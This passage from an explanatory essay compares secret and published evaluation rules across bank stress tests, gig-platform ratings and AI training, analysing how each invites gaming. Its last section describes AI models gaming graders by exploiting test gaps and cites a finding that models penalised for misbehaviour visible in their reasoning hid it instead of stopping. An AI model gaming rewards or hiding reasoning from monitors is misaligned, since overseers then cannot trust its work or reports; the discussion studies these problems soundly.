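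Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital each bank must have. Regulators express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula for what it calls the stress capital buffer:

$$\text{buffer} = \text{starting ratio} - \text{lowest projected ratio} + \text{a year's planned dividends}.$$

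Suppose a bank has \$500 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio falls from 12 percent to 9 percent in the imagined recession, and it plans dividends worth 0.5 percent of those assets. The 3-point fall plus the dividends gives a buffer of 3.5 percent. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5 percent brings the requirement to 8 percent, or \$40 billion, before any surcharge for the very largest banks. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and executives' bonuses.

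If this bank could shrink the projected fall by half a point without becoming safer, it would need \$2.5 billion less capital. But the buffer can't go below 2.5 percent, so a bank already at that floor doesn't have this reason to game the test.

### What banks could do with the model

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued in September 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the model would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test." Suppose the model assigns every office loan an 8 percent loss in a recession. A bank may know from its own records that some of these loans would lose 3 percent and others 15 percent, and that the riskier ones pay more interest. If it also knows the model, it can replace the safer loans with the riskier ones and get the same grade.

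Banks replied that if the model stayed secret, they could prepare as well as possible and still face an unexpected and costly failure. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, quote Tarullo's warning and build a model that includes both his concern and the banks'.

Their bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows $\omega$, the value of the risky asset in a crisis, while the regulator has only a model that estimates it with error. In one example, the safe asset always pays \$1, and the risky one pays \$2 in normal times and $\omega$, which is less than \$1, in a crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 10 percent chance, and a bank left with less than \$1 does \$8.50 of damage to everyone else. The risky asset then earns the bank at least 80 cents more on average than the safe one, however low $\omega$ is, but society is better off with it only if $\omega$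 is more than 50 cents.

If the bank buys the risky asset and the regulator's estimate is below the pass mark, the bank must sell it and bears a cost $c$, such as a fall in its share price. Let $u(\omega)$ be the bank's gain if it passes and $p$ its chance of passing. It buys the asset if

$$p\,u(\omega) - (1-p)\,c \ge 0.$$

A bank that has the regulator's model can work out its own grade, so $p$ is either 1 or 0. It buys every risky asset that will pass, including those it knows would do terribly in a crisis. Without the model, it has to judge $p$ from what it knows about the asset. A poor asset will probably get a low estimate, so the bank buys the asset only if $\omega$ is above some cutoff.

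This bank cares only about averages, so self-insurance plays no part. Secrecy works on it because its private knowledge helps to predict the grade. But the cutoff rises with the pass mark and with $c$, and it may rise too far. The bank then turns down assets that would have been good for society, which Leitner and Williams call underinvestment. As evidence that uncertainty can have this effect, they cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that uncertainty about new mortgage regulation led banks to lend less. The support is indirect, because that uncertainty was about the rules themselves, not a hidden model.

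### Why an easier secret test can beat a published one

Let $v(\omega)$ be the value of the risky asset to society, $G$ the distribution of $\omega$, and $1-F(s_p\mid\omega)$ the chance that an asset of quality $\omega$ reaches the pass mark $s_p$. The value of the whole arrangement to society is

$$\int_{\omega_0}^{\bar\omega} [1-F(s_p\mid\omega)]\,v(\omega)\,dG(\omega),$$

where $\bar\omega$ is the highest possible quality and $\omega_0$ the lowest at which the bank buys. Publishing the model puts $\omega_0$ at the very bottom of the range, and secrecy raises it.

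Suppose the regulator makes the best published test secret without changing the pass mark. If the bank responds by dropping only its worst assets, society gains. If the bank becomes so cautious that society loses, the regulator can lower the pass mark until the bank buys exactly the assets that society wants. More of those assets also pass at the lower mark. Leitner and Williams conclude that full secrecy always beats full publication if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

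A simpler case with only two kinds of asset shows how much the decision to publish matters. Suppose banks are considering 100 good assets and 100 bad ones, and the regulator's model scores each from 1 to 4. Of the good assets, 10 score 1, 20 score 2, 30 score 3 and 40 score 4. These numbers are reversed for the bad assets. A bank gains \$10 million from any asset that passes. Society gains \$10 million from each good asset that a bank keeps and loses \$12 million from each bad one.

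| Cost of failing | What the regulator does | Good assets kept | Bad assets kept | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$30 million | Publishes the model, pass mark 3 | 70 | 30 | \$340 million |
| \$30 million | Keeps it secret, pass mark 3 | 0 | 0 | \$0 |
| \$30 million | Keeps it secret, pass mark 2 | 90 | 0 | \$900 million |
| \$30 million | Reveals only scores of 1, pass mark 3 | 70 | 0 | \$700 million |
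| \$3 million | Keeps it secret, pass mark 3 | 70 | 30 | \$340 million |
| \$3 million | Keeps it secret, pass mark 4 | 40 | 0 | \$400 million |
| \$3 million | Reveals only scores of 4, pass mark 3 | 70 | 10 | \$580 million |
| \$2 million | Reveals only scores of 3, pass mark 3 | 70 | 20 | \$460 million |

When failing costs \$30 million and the pass mark is 3, a bank with a good asset has a 70 percent chance of passing. It doesn't buy, because its expected gain from passing is \$7 million and its expected loss from failing is \$9 million. Lowering the mark to 2 raises its chance to 90 percent, so it buys. A bank with a bad asset still doesn't buy, because its chance of passing is only 60 percent even at the lower mark.

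### When to reveal some of the scores

If the law fixes the pass mark at 3, the regulator can still help by warning banks whose assets score 1. A bank that gets no warning then knows its score is at least 2. This raises the chance of passing to 78 percent for a good asset, which is just enough, and to 50 percent for a bad one, which is too low. Leitner and Williams call this a cutoff rule because the regulator reveals only whether the score is above or below a set level.

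A cutoff rule can also be useful when banks have little to fear from failing. If failing costs a bank \$3 million and the pass mark is 3, keeping the model secret deters no bank from buying. Raising the mark to 4 deters the banks with bad assets but rejects 60 of the 100 good assets. The regulator does better by leaving the mark at 3 and telling banks when they score 4. Those banks all buy, including the 10 with bad assets. A bank that isn't told this knows it scored 3 or less, so its chance of passing is two in nine if its asset is bad and one in two if it is good. At those odds, only the banks with good assets buy.

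If failing costs \$2 million, a two-in-nine chance of passing is enough to attract a bank with a bad asset too, and no cutoff rule gains society more than \$400 million. The regulator can raise the gain to \$460 million by revealing scores of 3 and staying silent about 1, 2 and 4. A bank with a bad asset that hears nothing then has only a one-in-eight chance of passing, so it stays away, while a bank with a good asset that hears nothing has a four-in-seven chance. The paper's published version (2023) calls such rules single-peaked. Encouragement here peaks at a score of 3. More generally, the regulator gives one message for the lowest and highest scores, another for the next lowest and next highest, and so on. A bank supervisor seems unlikely to leave the safest assets in doubt deliberately, so the cutoff rule is probably the more practical result.

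Secrecy can be worse than full publication if banks differ greatly and must all meet the same pass mark. Suppose failing would cost some banks \$100 million and others \$3 million, and each group is considering the same mix of 200 assets as before. If the regulator publishes the model and sets a pass mark of 3, society gains \$680 million. Under secrecy, the first group buys nothing unless every asset passes, and society gains at most \$400 million, all from the second group.

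The regulator also has to stick to its pass mark. In the example with a pass mark of 2, only banks with good assets buy, so any asset that fails the test is a good one. The regulator would then like to pass it, but if banks expected that, those with bad assets would buy too.

In Leitner and Williams's model, a bank either passes or fails the test, whereas since 2020 the Fed's test has raised or lowered a bank's capital requirement by degrees. A bank that guesses the Fed's model slightly wrong may need a little more capital than it planned for, but it doesn't fail. This probably makes underinvestment less of a danger in the United States today than in Leitner and Williams's model, and so weakens one of the best arguments for publication.

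### From a few equations to the whole model

In February 2019 the Fed published some of its equations and the main variables in each model, and showed how the models worked on made-up loan portfolios. Banks still couldn't work out exactly how a change in their business would affect their results.

In December 2024 the Fed's Board announced that it would propose publishing the models, and bank trade associations sued it the same month. Board members disagreed about its motives. Governor Michael Barr described the changes as a policy choice to respond to the litigation. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

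The proposal came on October 24, 2025, a week after Fed staff set out the reasons for it in a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). They expected publication to increase confidence that the test was fair and to let academics, analysts and banks suggest improvements. They also expected banks to face fewer surprises and plan better, and investors to judge a bank's risks more easily. They acknowledged that banks might all come to rely on the same model, and that the Fed might be slower to correct its models while risks built up where the models were too lenient.

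The Fed published the models' complete documentation with the proposal, before the public could comment on whether to disclose them. In February 2026 the Board left each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027. Bowman said this would give the Fed time to correct any deficiencies the comments revealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

The Fed's Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed will ask for comments every year on the imagined recession and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from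 year to year, with no material change in their overall level.

### Barr's objections

Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) makes the fullest case against publishing the models and predicts three kinds of gaming. Banks would buy more of the assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They would adjust their balance sheets to look safer than they were. They would also take out temporary hedges (trades that offset losses) to reduce their projected losses, though they couldn't realistically keep those hedges in place during a real crisis. If many banks crowded into the same favorably treated assets, one bad market could hurt them all at once.

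Barr also feared that the models would stop improving, because the Fed's changes would need a long public review. The firm Li and colleagues describe replaces its measures at random, but under the new process banks will hear of each important change well before it takes effect. Banks also have good reason to object only where a model is too harsh, so Barr expected their comments to push requirements steadily down.

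According to Barr, if the Fed had used its proposed models of credit, market and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly \$115 billion. The Board expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model uses the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. The \$115 billion is the effect of redesigning the models, which the Fed could have done without publishing them, and is not an estimate of gaming. Barr noted that the Board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

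The Board and Barr agree that publishing the model makes the test more predictable, but they disagree about whether that is good. Banks hold some capital above their requirement, partly in case the next test goes badly, and a more predictable test lets them hold less of it. The Board thinks this gives banks more room to lend, while Barr thinks it leaves them less able to survive a shock that the test didn't include.

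A month before the proposal, Barr suggested separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). This resembles Barlevy and Neal's plan to measure schools' progress with a test that carries no rewards. Banks would have less to gain from gaming the test, and the Fed could change it freely to look for new risks. But the Fed would need another way to set capital requirements, and banks might game that instead.

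### What banks can see, and what they can't

The Fed now publishes its models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and explains why it chose them over the alternatives it considered. A bank can therefore estimate how a planned purchase would change its capital requirement. The Fed also publishes a draft of each year's hypothetical recession and of the sudden fall in markets that it applies to banks with large trading businesses. The 2025 proposal includes guides to how the Fed will set nine variables in the recession, including unemployment, house prices and share prices.

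Some uncertainty remains, and not every safeguard depends on it:

| Safeguard | How it limits gaming | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed takes the main balance sheet from September 30 and releases the draft recession around October 15 | Banks can't rearrange those accounts after seeing the recession | The guides make the recession easier to predict, and banks know the date of the accounts |
| The Fed may measure trading positions on any date within a range, which the proposal widens | Looking safe on one day is less useful | This helps only if banks don't know the date in advance |
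| Trading banks face two market shocks, and the one causing the larger loss counts | Hedging against only one of them doesn't lower the result | Banks can still hedge temporarily against both |
| The Fed can make smaller changes to its models without asking for comments first | Banks can't be sure that every detail will stay the same | Under the proposal, a change that could move any one bank's ratio by 0.2 points needs comments |

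The dates and the 0.2-point limit come from the 2025 proposal. The two market shocks would still limit gaming if banks knew both in advance, just as an open rule can when it pays an operator for whichever measure is lower. But knowing the date of the main accounts encourages the kind of timing that Zou found around pollution monitors.

It is too early to measure any gaming that results from publication. In the 2026 test, the first that the Fed ran after publishing its models, banks' capital fell less than in any test since 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). But the Fed had already frozen the buffers, so banks couldn't have lowered their requirements by gaming the test. The Fed had also changed the models in ways that made the test less severe, according to *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*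 (Barr, 2026). Once results affect requirements again, researchers could check whether banks buy more of the assets that the published models treat leniently, and whether they add hedges before September 30 and drop them soon after.

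## What does secrecy do to trust and fairness?

Large banks could sue the Federal Reserve over its secret models, but a freelancer whose rating drops for no visible reason usually has no such option. The risk premium does not include the goodwill an employer may lose by hiding the rules, or the harm to people wrongly judged under them.

### A rating that nobody could explain

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied a freelance hiring website that replaced a rating its workers understood with one they didn't. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing freelancers, collecting documents and using the site as a registered member.

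Under the old system, clients scored each finished project, and the platform averaged the scores, giving more weight to more valuable projects. If the weights were proportional to value, a freelancer with five stars on a \$900 project and three on a \$100 project would have been rated 4.8.

Freelancers can game this kind of rating. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) describes research by Rahman and Lindsey Cameron in which some freelancers offered discounts for a high rating or demanded five stars before starting work. Others asked a friendly client to split one project into several contracts to collect several good ratings. On the platform in Rahman's 2021 study, nearly every worker ended up with almost five stars, and the ratings no longer helped clients choose between them.

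The platform then introduced a new score with a secret formula, which gave far fewer freelancers top marks. Rahman described the effects in a post for the blog Marxist Sociology, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021). When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell even though nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out why. Those who thought they had cracked the formula had trouble confirming it, because the formula had changed or seemed to work differently for other people. The platform offered no appeal and no further explanation.

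Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their score, while others did less on the platform, depending partly on how much they relied on it for income and whether their score had already fallen. According to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform and had recently lost points tended to experiment, while those who hadn't lost any limited their activity to protect their score. Rahman's blog post gives a different example, in which freelancers who relied on the platform and saw their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, although this could get their accounts suspended. Those who relied on it less looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

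Unlike the operator in the two-task model, the freelancers had no list of what might count, so they couldn't reduce their risk by spreading their effort over the right things. In a 2019 dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman called their behavior "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether anything they did had helped.

In the model, the employer bears the cost of risk, but on the platform freelancers probably bore much of it, because those who depended on the platform had nowhere comparable to go. The platform still lost revenue when freelancers took clients elsewhere, because it earned nothing from private deals.

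Rahman's study is good evidence of how people react to an opaque score but weaker evidence of whether the score worked. A wider spread of ratings doesn't prove that the people at the top did better work. The platform hid the formula and cut the number of top scores at the same time, and a published formula that lowered people's scores would have upset them too. A study of one platform also can't show how workers react in general. Bellesia (2023) notes in *Algorithms and their Affordances* that researchers still debate whether algorithms simply constrain workers or leave them room to do well.

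### Does control make people work less?

In *Distrust* (2004; final version 2006), Falk and Kosfeld studied a related harm in the laboratory. They gave each agent 120 points. The agent could pass any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Giving stood for effort, since it left the agent with fewer points and benefited the principal.

The principal could either let the agent choose freely how much to give or require a minimum gift. Agents decided what they would give in each case before they learned the principal's choice. A selfish agent would give nothing if there were no minimum and exactly the minimum if there were one, so requiring a minimum looks like the safe choice.

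| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift without the minimum | Average gift with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 25 | about 12 |
| 10 | about 23 | about 18 |
| 20 | about 17 | about 25 |

Requiring agents to give at least 10 points lowered the principal's earnings by roughly 10 points on average, because generous agents cut their gifts by more than selfish ones raised theirs. A minimum of 20 left the principal better off because it made selfish agents give so much more. Most principals chose not to require a minimum. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

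Later experiments suggest that this effect is real but often smaller. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the tests of the two lower minimums three times with 364 participants, and the final version in 2012 added a fourth repetition. Some agents again gave less when the principal required a minimum, but usually not by enough to make the minimum backfire. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) likewise attribute this aversion to only some agents, so a minimum may help some employers and hurt others.

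These experiments bear only indirectly on secrecy, because the agents knew what minimum they faced. The minimum also restricted what they could do, whereas a hidden formula obscures the reward without restricting how people work. But how people interpret the principal's motives may carry over. Workers may reasonably conclude that an employer who hides a formula to prevent gaming expects them to cheat. They would probably take less offense at a coin toss that applied to everyone.

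If secrecy reduces workers' goodwill, the harm may be greatest in work that the scheme never rewards. An operator whose pay depends on a coin toss between parts and maintenance, for example, has no financial reason to train a new colleague, so the employer relies on goodwill for that. To test this directly, an experimenter could pay some people under a hidden formula and others under a published one, with the same average reward, and compare how much unpaid help they give.

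### Errors, appeals and bias

People who can't see a rule can't check whether the principal has applied it correctly. A freelancer who expected 4.8 and saw 4.2 could have pointed to the mistake under the old rating, but under the new one a mistake would have looked like any other unexplained fall. Many freelancers on the website Upwork similarly don't know what makes them visible to clients or how the site weighs their ratings, according to Tech Policy Press' *The flexibility trap*.

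Mistakes seem to be common when companies use software to judge workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had shut them out of an app at least once, and the company later cleared nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed. The survey doesn't show that secrecy caused the mistakes, and published rules produce errors too. But workers will find it harder to answer an accusation if they don't know what it is based on.

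Bias can be even harder to detect. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized riders. Deliveroo's ranking system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. A rider who saw only a low ranking would have had little chance of discovering this.

Outsiders can sometimes find a pattern by comparing many workers. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces* describes a study of 3,707 profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and 9,788 from the freelance site Fiverr. But one of the researchers, Christo Wilson, acknowledged that they could never be sure how the rankings worked. Wilson suspected that TaskRabbit's algorithm used customer feedback, which can be biased.

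Uncertainty may also make workers too careful about their ratings. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. Encouraging people to do everything that might count is harmless with parts and maintenance, but not when it leads drivers to accept dangerous passengers.

LAB University of Applied Sciences' *Beyond the black box* cautions against relying too heavily on disclosure, because disclosing a rule doesn't make it fair. A published rule could penalize strikers just as much as a secret one. The article also cites research suggesting that too much information can make a system feel less fair, and that workers judge fairness mainly by whether their pay matches their effort. These findings are a reason to keep explanations short, but not to withhold them, since a worker who usually ignores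 the formula may need it after a wrongful suspension.

### Can a lottery be fair?

A lottery avoids many of these problems if the principal publishes the formulas and the odds. The procedure is then open, even though nobody can predict the result. After the draw, the operator knows which measure counted, can dispute its recorded value, and can work out the bonus.

The operator can also check whether the toss is fair. Suppose the employer promises a fair toss every month, but the operator suspects that the employer always pays for whichever measure is lower. The chance that a fair coin would pick the lower measure all twelve times in a year is 1 in 4,096. If the odds were secret, the operator would have nothing to compare the results with.

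Explaining a past result does no harm if what counts next time is drawn independently, but a platform that explains every score while keeping the same secret formula will gradually reveal that formula. Bevan and Hood's proposal to disclose what counted only afterwards therefore works best if what counts keeps changing.

Some people will still object that equal work doesn't always earn equal pay. In the earlier example, the average bonus is about a quarter larger if the toss favors the operator's easier task. If every operator has a separate toss, two people who do identical work can receive different bonuses. If a single toss covers everyone, identical workers are treated alike, but parts-minded operators do better than maintenance-minded ones when the toss favors parts. This luck tends to even out over many monthly tosses, but an annual bonus gives operators few chances to recover from a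 bad one. The operators in Ederer and colleagues' model don't compare their pay with anyone else's, so the risk premium doesn't account for any resentment over unequal bonuses.

A lottery might not have helped the freelance platform much either. The platform's ratings were too high partly because workers could influence the clients who gave them. Choosing randomly between two measures would not stop that if both depended on clients' scores.

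### What European law makes platforms reveal

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires online marketplaces to tell the businesses that sell through them which main parameters determine their ranking, and why those parameters matter more than others. But marketplaces don't have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

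A hotel can therefore learn that guest reviews and cancellations affect its position on a booking site without learning the exact weight of each. The regulation covers only businesses that sell to consumers, so it doesn't help a freelancer whose clients are companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it because newer laws overlap with much of it.

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives more rights to the about 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or fire them. Workers can also ask for a human to review important decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rights address much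 of the fairness argument without requiring pay to be predictable.

Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. This would make it hard to replace a measure without warning, as the firm in Li and colleagues' model does. A platform could perhaps consult the representatives about a list of possible measures and the odds of each, then draw from the list without further notice.

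EU countries had to pass national laws implementing the directive by December 2, 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

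Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft law. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the upper house of the German parliament had urged the government to produce one. According to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, the main provisions of the Czech draft should apply from January 1, 2027.

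In most of the EU, workers therefore still depend largely on older laws, which can carry heavy penalties. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers, but by then the drivers had lost their work.

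## Do hidden or varied tests stop trained AI models from gaming them?

An AI model can game a test much as a worker can, although it can't appeal against its score or take its work to another platform. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and its score usually leaves out something the developers care about. A coding model, for example, can raise its score by writing better software or by exploiting a gap in the tests.

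Developers keep some tests secret and vary others to prevent gaming. Secrecy helps them measure a model accurately, but it does much less to make a model balance its work than to make a risk-averse machine operator do so.

### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test uses items that are not in the model's training data and that its developers do not see while building the model. A model that has only memorized its training examples will do badly on such a test, so the score is a fair estimate of how well the model would do on other tasks of the same kind.

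The estimate gets worse with repeated use. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and 1,000 people submit random guesses. Each gets half the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 50 questions, or 0.5 percentage points. With $n$ questions and $k$ guessers, the best score beats chance on average by no more than

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

which is about 1.9 points here. The actual average is about 1.6 points, so the winner scores 51.6 percent without knowing anything. On a test with only 100 questions, the winner would score about 66 percent.

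*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes it as a well-known problem in machine learning that researchers often try many models on the same held-out data and report only the best.

Someone who sees each score before making the next submission can do much better. Suppose one person submits all 1,000 sets of random guesses and reverses every answer in any set that scores below 50 percent, which puts that set above 50 percent. Each set then scores about 50.4 percent, and a majority vote of the 1,000 sets on each question scores about 60 percent. The same method would still get only half of any new questions right, because the person has learned only which guesses happened to suit this test.

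### Revealing less with each score

Organizers of machine learning competitions had this problem long before today's AI models. They usually rounded the scores or limited how often people could submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) called these measures poorly understood and proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee. Under this rule, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

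With a margin of one point, the person submitting random guesses would probably see the score change no more than twice in 1,000 attempts. They could no longer tell which sets of guesses were slightly better than chance, so the majority vote would not work.

The protection requires a lot of data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as

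$$\frac{M}{\epsilon^3},$$

where $M$ is the number of accounts one person controls. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items, and someone with ten accounts makes the organizer need ten times as many.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout is meant for researchers who repeatedly use the same data. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) traces the idea to differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. It also notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out items, and beyond that limit researchers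 need new data.

As in Bevan and Hood's proposal for hospital targets, the organizers can publish either procedure in full as long as they keep the items hidden.

### Leaderboards for today's models

Many benchmarks that developers use to compare models are public. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects. The original fixes are public too, so a model may have been trained on them. LiveCodeBench reduces this risk by regularly adding new problems from programming contests, so testers can choose ones published after a model's training data ends.

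New questions make it hard to compare students from different years, but testers can give last year's AI model the new questions if they still have access to it. Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes.

Hidden questions also don't help if developers can hide their failed attempts. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. There is no fixed list of questions to memorize. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

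Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck shifts each one's rating with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-rated one will appear about 10 points better than it is. If the site published all 27 scores, readers could allow for this.

Some companies also learned more than others about what voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Even limited extra data could raise a model's performance by up to 112 percent on a test made from similar questions. The study concludes that developers were fitting their models to the site instead of improving them in general.

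### What training does with a lottery

Suppose a developer wants a coding model to write programs that are both correct and easy to read. A grader scores each quality from 0 to 1, and after every attempt a coin toss decides which score becomes the reward. The model could learn a lopsided style that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for readability, or a balanced style that scores 0.5 for both. Training favors the lopsided style because its average reward is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the balanced style.

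A risk-averse worker might choose the balanced style instead. Someone who valued each reward by its square root, for example, would value the balanced style at 0.707 and the lopsided one at 0.698. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes only average reward, so it lacks the risk aversion that the lottery depends on.

The same is true of any lottery over linear formulas. Let $x_i$ be the model's score on measure $i$, let $w_{ji}$ be the weight that formula $j$ gives that measure, and let $p_j$ be the chance of drawing formula $j$. The expected reward is

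$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_j p_j\sum_i w_{ji}x_i=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j p_jw_{ji}\Big)x_i.$$

The right side is the model's reward under a single published formula with the average weights. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to reward correctness or readability is therefore equivalent, for training purposes, to giving half a point for each.

The lottery doesn't change the direction of training either. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the model after each attempt $a$ in proportion to

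$$R\,\nabla\log\pi(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt and $\nabla\log\pi(a)$ is the direction of change that makes it more likely. If the draw doesn't depend on the attempt, averaging over many draws replaces $R$ with the average reward. The lottery only adds noise, which slows training down.

Some training methods divide each reward by how much rewards vary within a group of attempts, which can change how much each measure counts. But if one draw covers the whole group, a published average of the rescaled measures would still train the model in the same direction.

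A developer who wants balance can write it into the reward. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the balanced style would get 0.5 and the lopsided one 0.2. The same open rule could replace the lottery for a very risk-averse operator, and it works on a model even if the model has no risk aversion.

### When all the copies face the same draw

Something like risk aversion can appear if developers copy or discard whole models according to a result the models share. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers a population of copies of an AI agent. In each generation, every copy either puts its task first or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear.

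A single copy has the best chance of surviving a generation if it chooses the task. But if every copy does this, they all die the first time the environment rewards conduct, which has an 89 percent chance of happening within ten generations. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of the copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct. If each survivor makes three copies, the population grows by an average factor of about 1.8 per generation with this split, compared with 1.5 for an even split.

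This is diversification, like the operator's self-insurance, but it would not reassure a developer who wanted every copy to follow the rule. In the most successful population, the share of copies that follow the rule matches how often the environment rewards following it. If the environment rewards following it one time in five, four-fifths of the copies ignore it. All of them follow the rule only if the environment never rewards breaking it.

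Brennan and colleagues note that the result depends on the copies facing the same draw and on the losers leaving no copies. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses thousands of separate draws to adjust a single model, so the expected-reward argument is probably a better guide to training. The population model may be more relevant when developers repeatedly choose which whole versions of a model to keep.

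### Testing everything some of the time

Random testing can still prevent a model from neglecting part of its work. Suppose a developer wants a model to handle 100 kinds of task but can train it on only ten in each round. If the developer picks ten at random each time, each kind will come up about 100 times in 1,000 rounds. If the developer always uses the same ten, the model will get no practice at the other 90. Unlike Lazear's students, who learn a topic because it might come up on the exam, the model improves at a task by being trained on it.

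Random audits can discourage cheating in a similar way. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 30 percent of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. An attempt that cheats always passes the ordinary tests, but the developer audits a share $p$ of attempts, and an audit detects cheating with probability $d$. If the developer gives detected cheating a reward of −4, cheating earns an average of

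$$1-5pd.$$

Honest work earns 0.3, so cheating earns less if $pd$ is above 0.14. With perfect detection, the developer needs to audit just over 14 percent of attempts. If detected cheating earned zero instead of a penalty, the developer would have to audit more than 70 percent.

This works only if the audit can detect every kind of cheating. Otherwise, training would reduce the kinds it catches and still reward the others. Brennan and colleagues mention an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalized misbehavior visible in models' written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping it.

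A fixed grader also doesn't stay secret for long, because the reward for each attempt gives some information about what the grader accepts. Unlike the worker in Li and colleagues' model, who risks losing the job by trying a shortcut, an AI model can try thousands of shortcuts and continue training.

### Keeping a measure out of training

Unlike a measure that might count toward an operator's bonus, a held-out test never affects the reward a model receives in training, so it doesn't push the model to do better or to game the test. The score therefore remains a useful sign of how the model behaves elsewhere, but holding out a test doesn't by itself improve that behavior.

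Training on other measures can still change what the hidden test measures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

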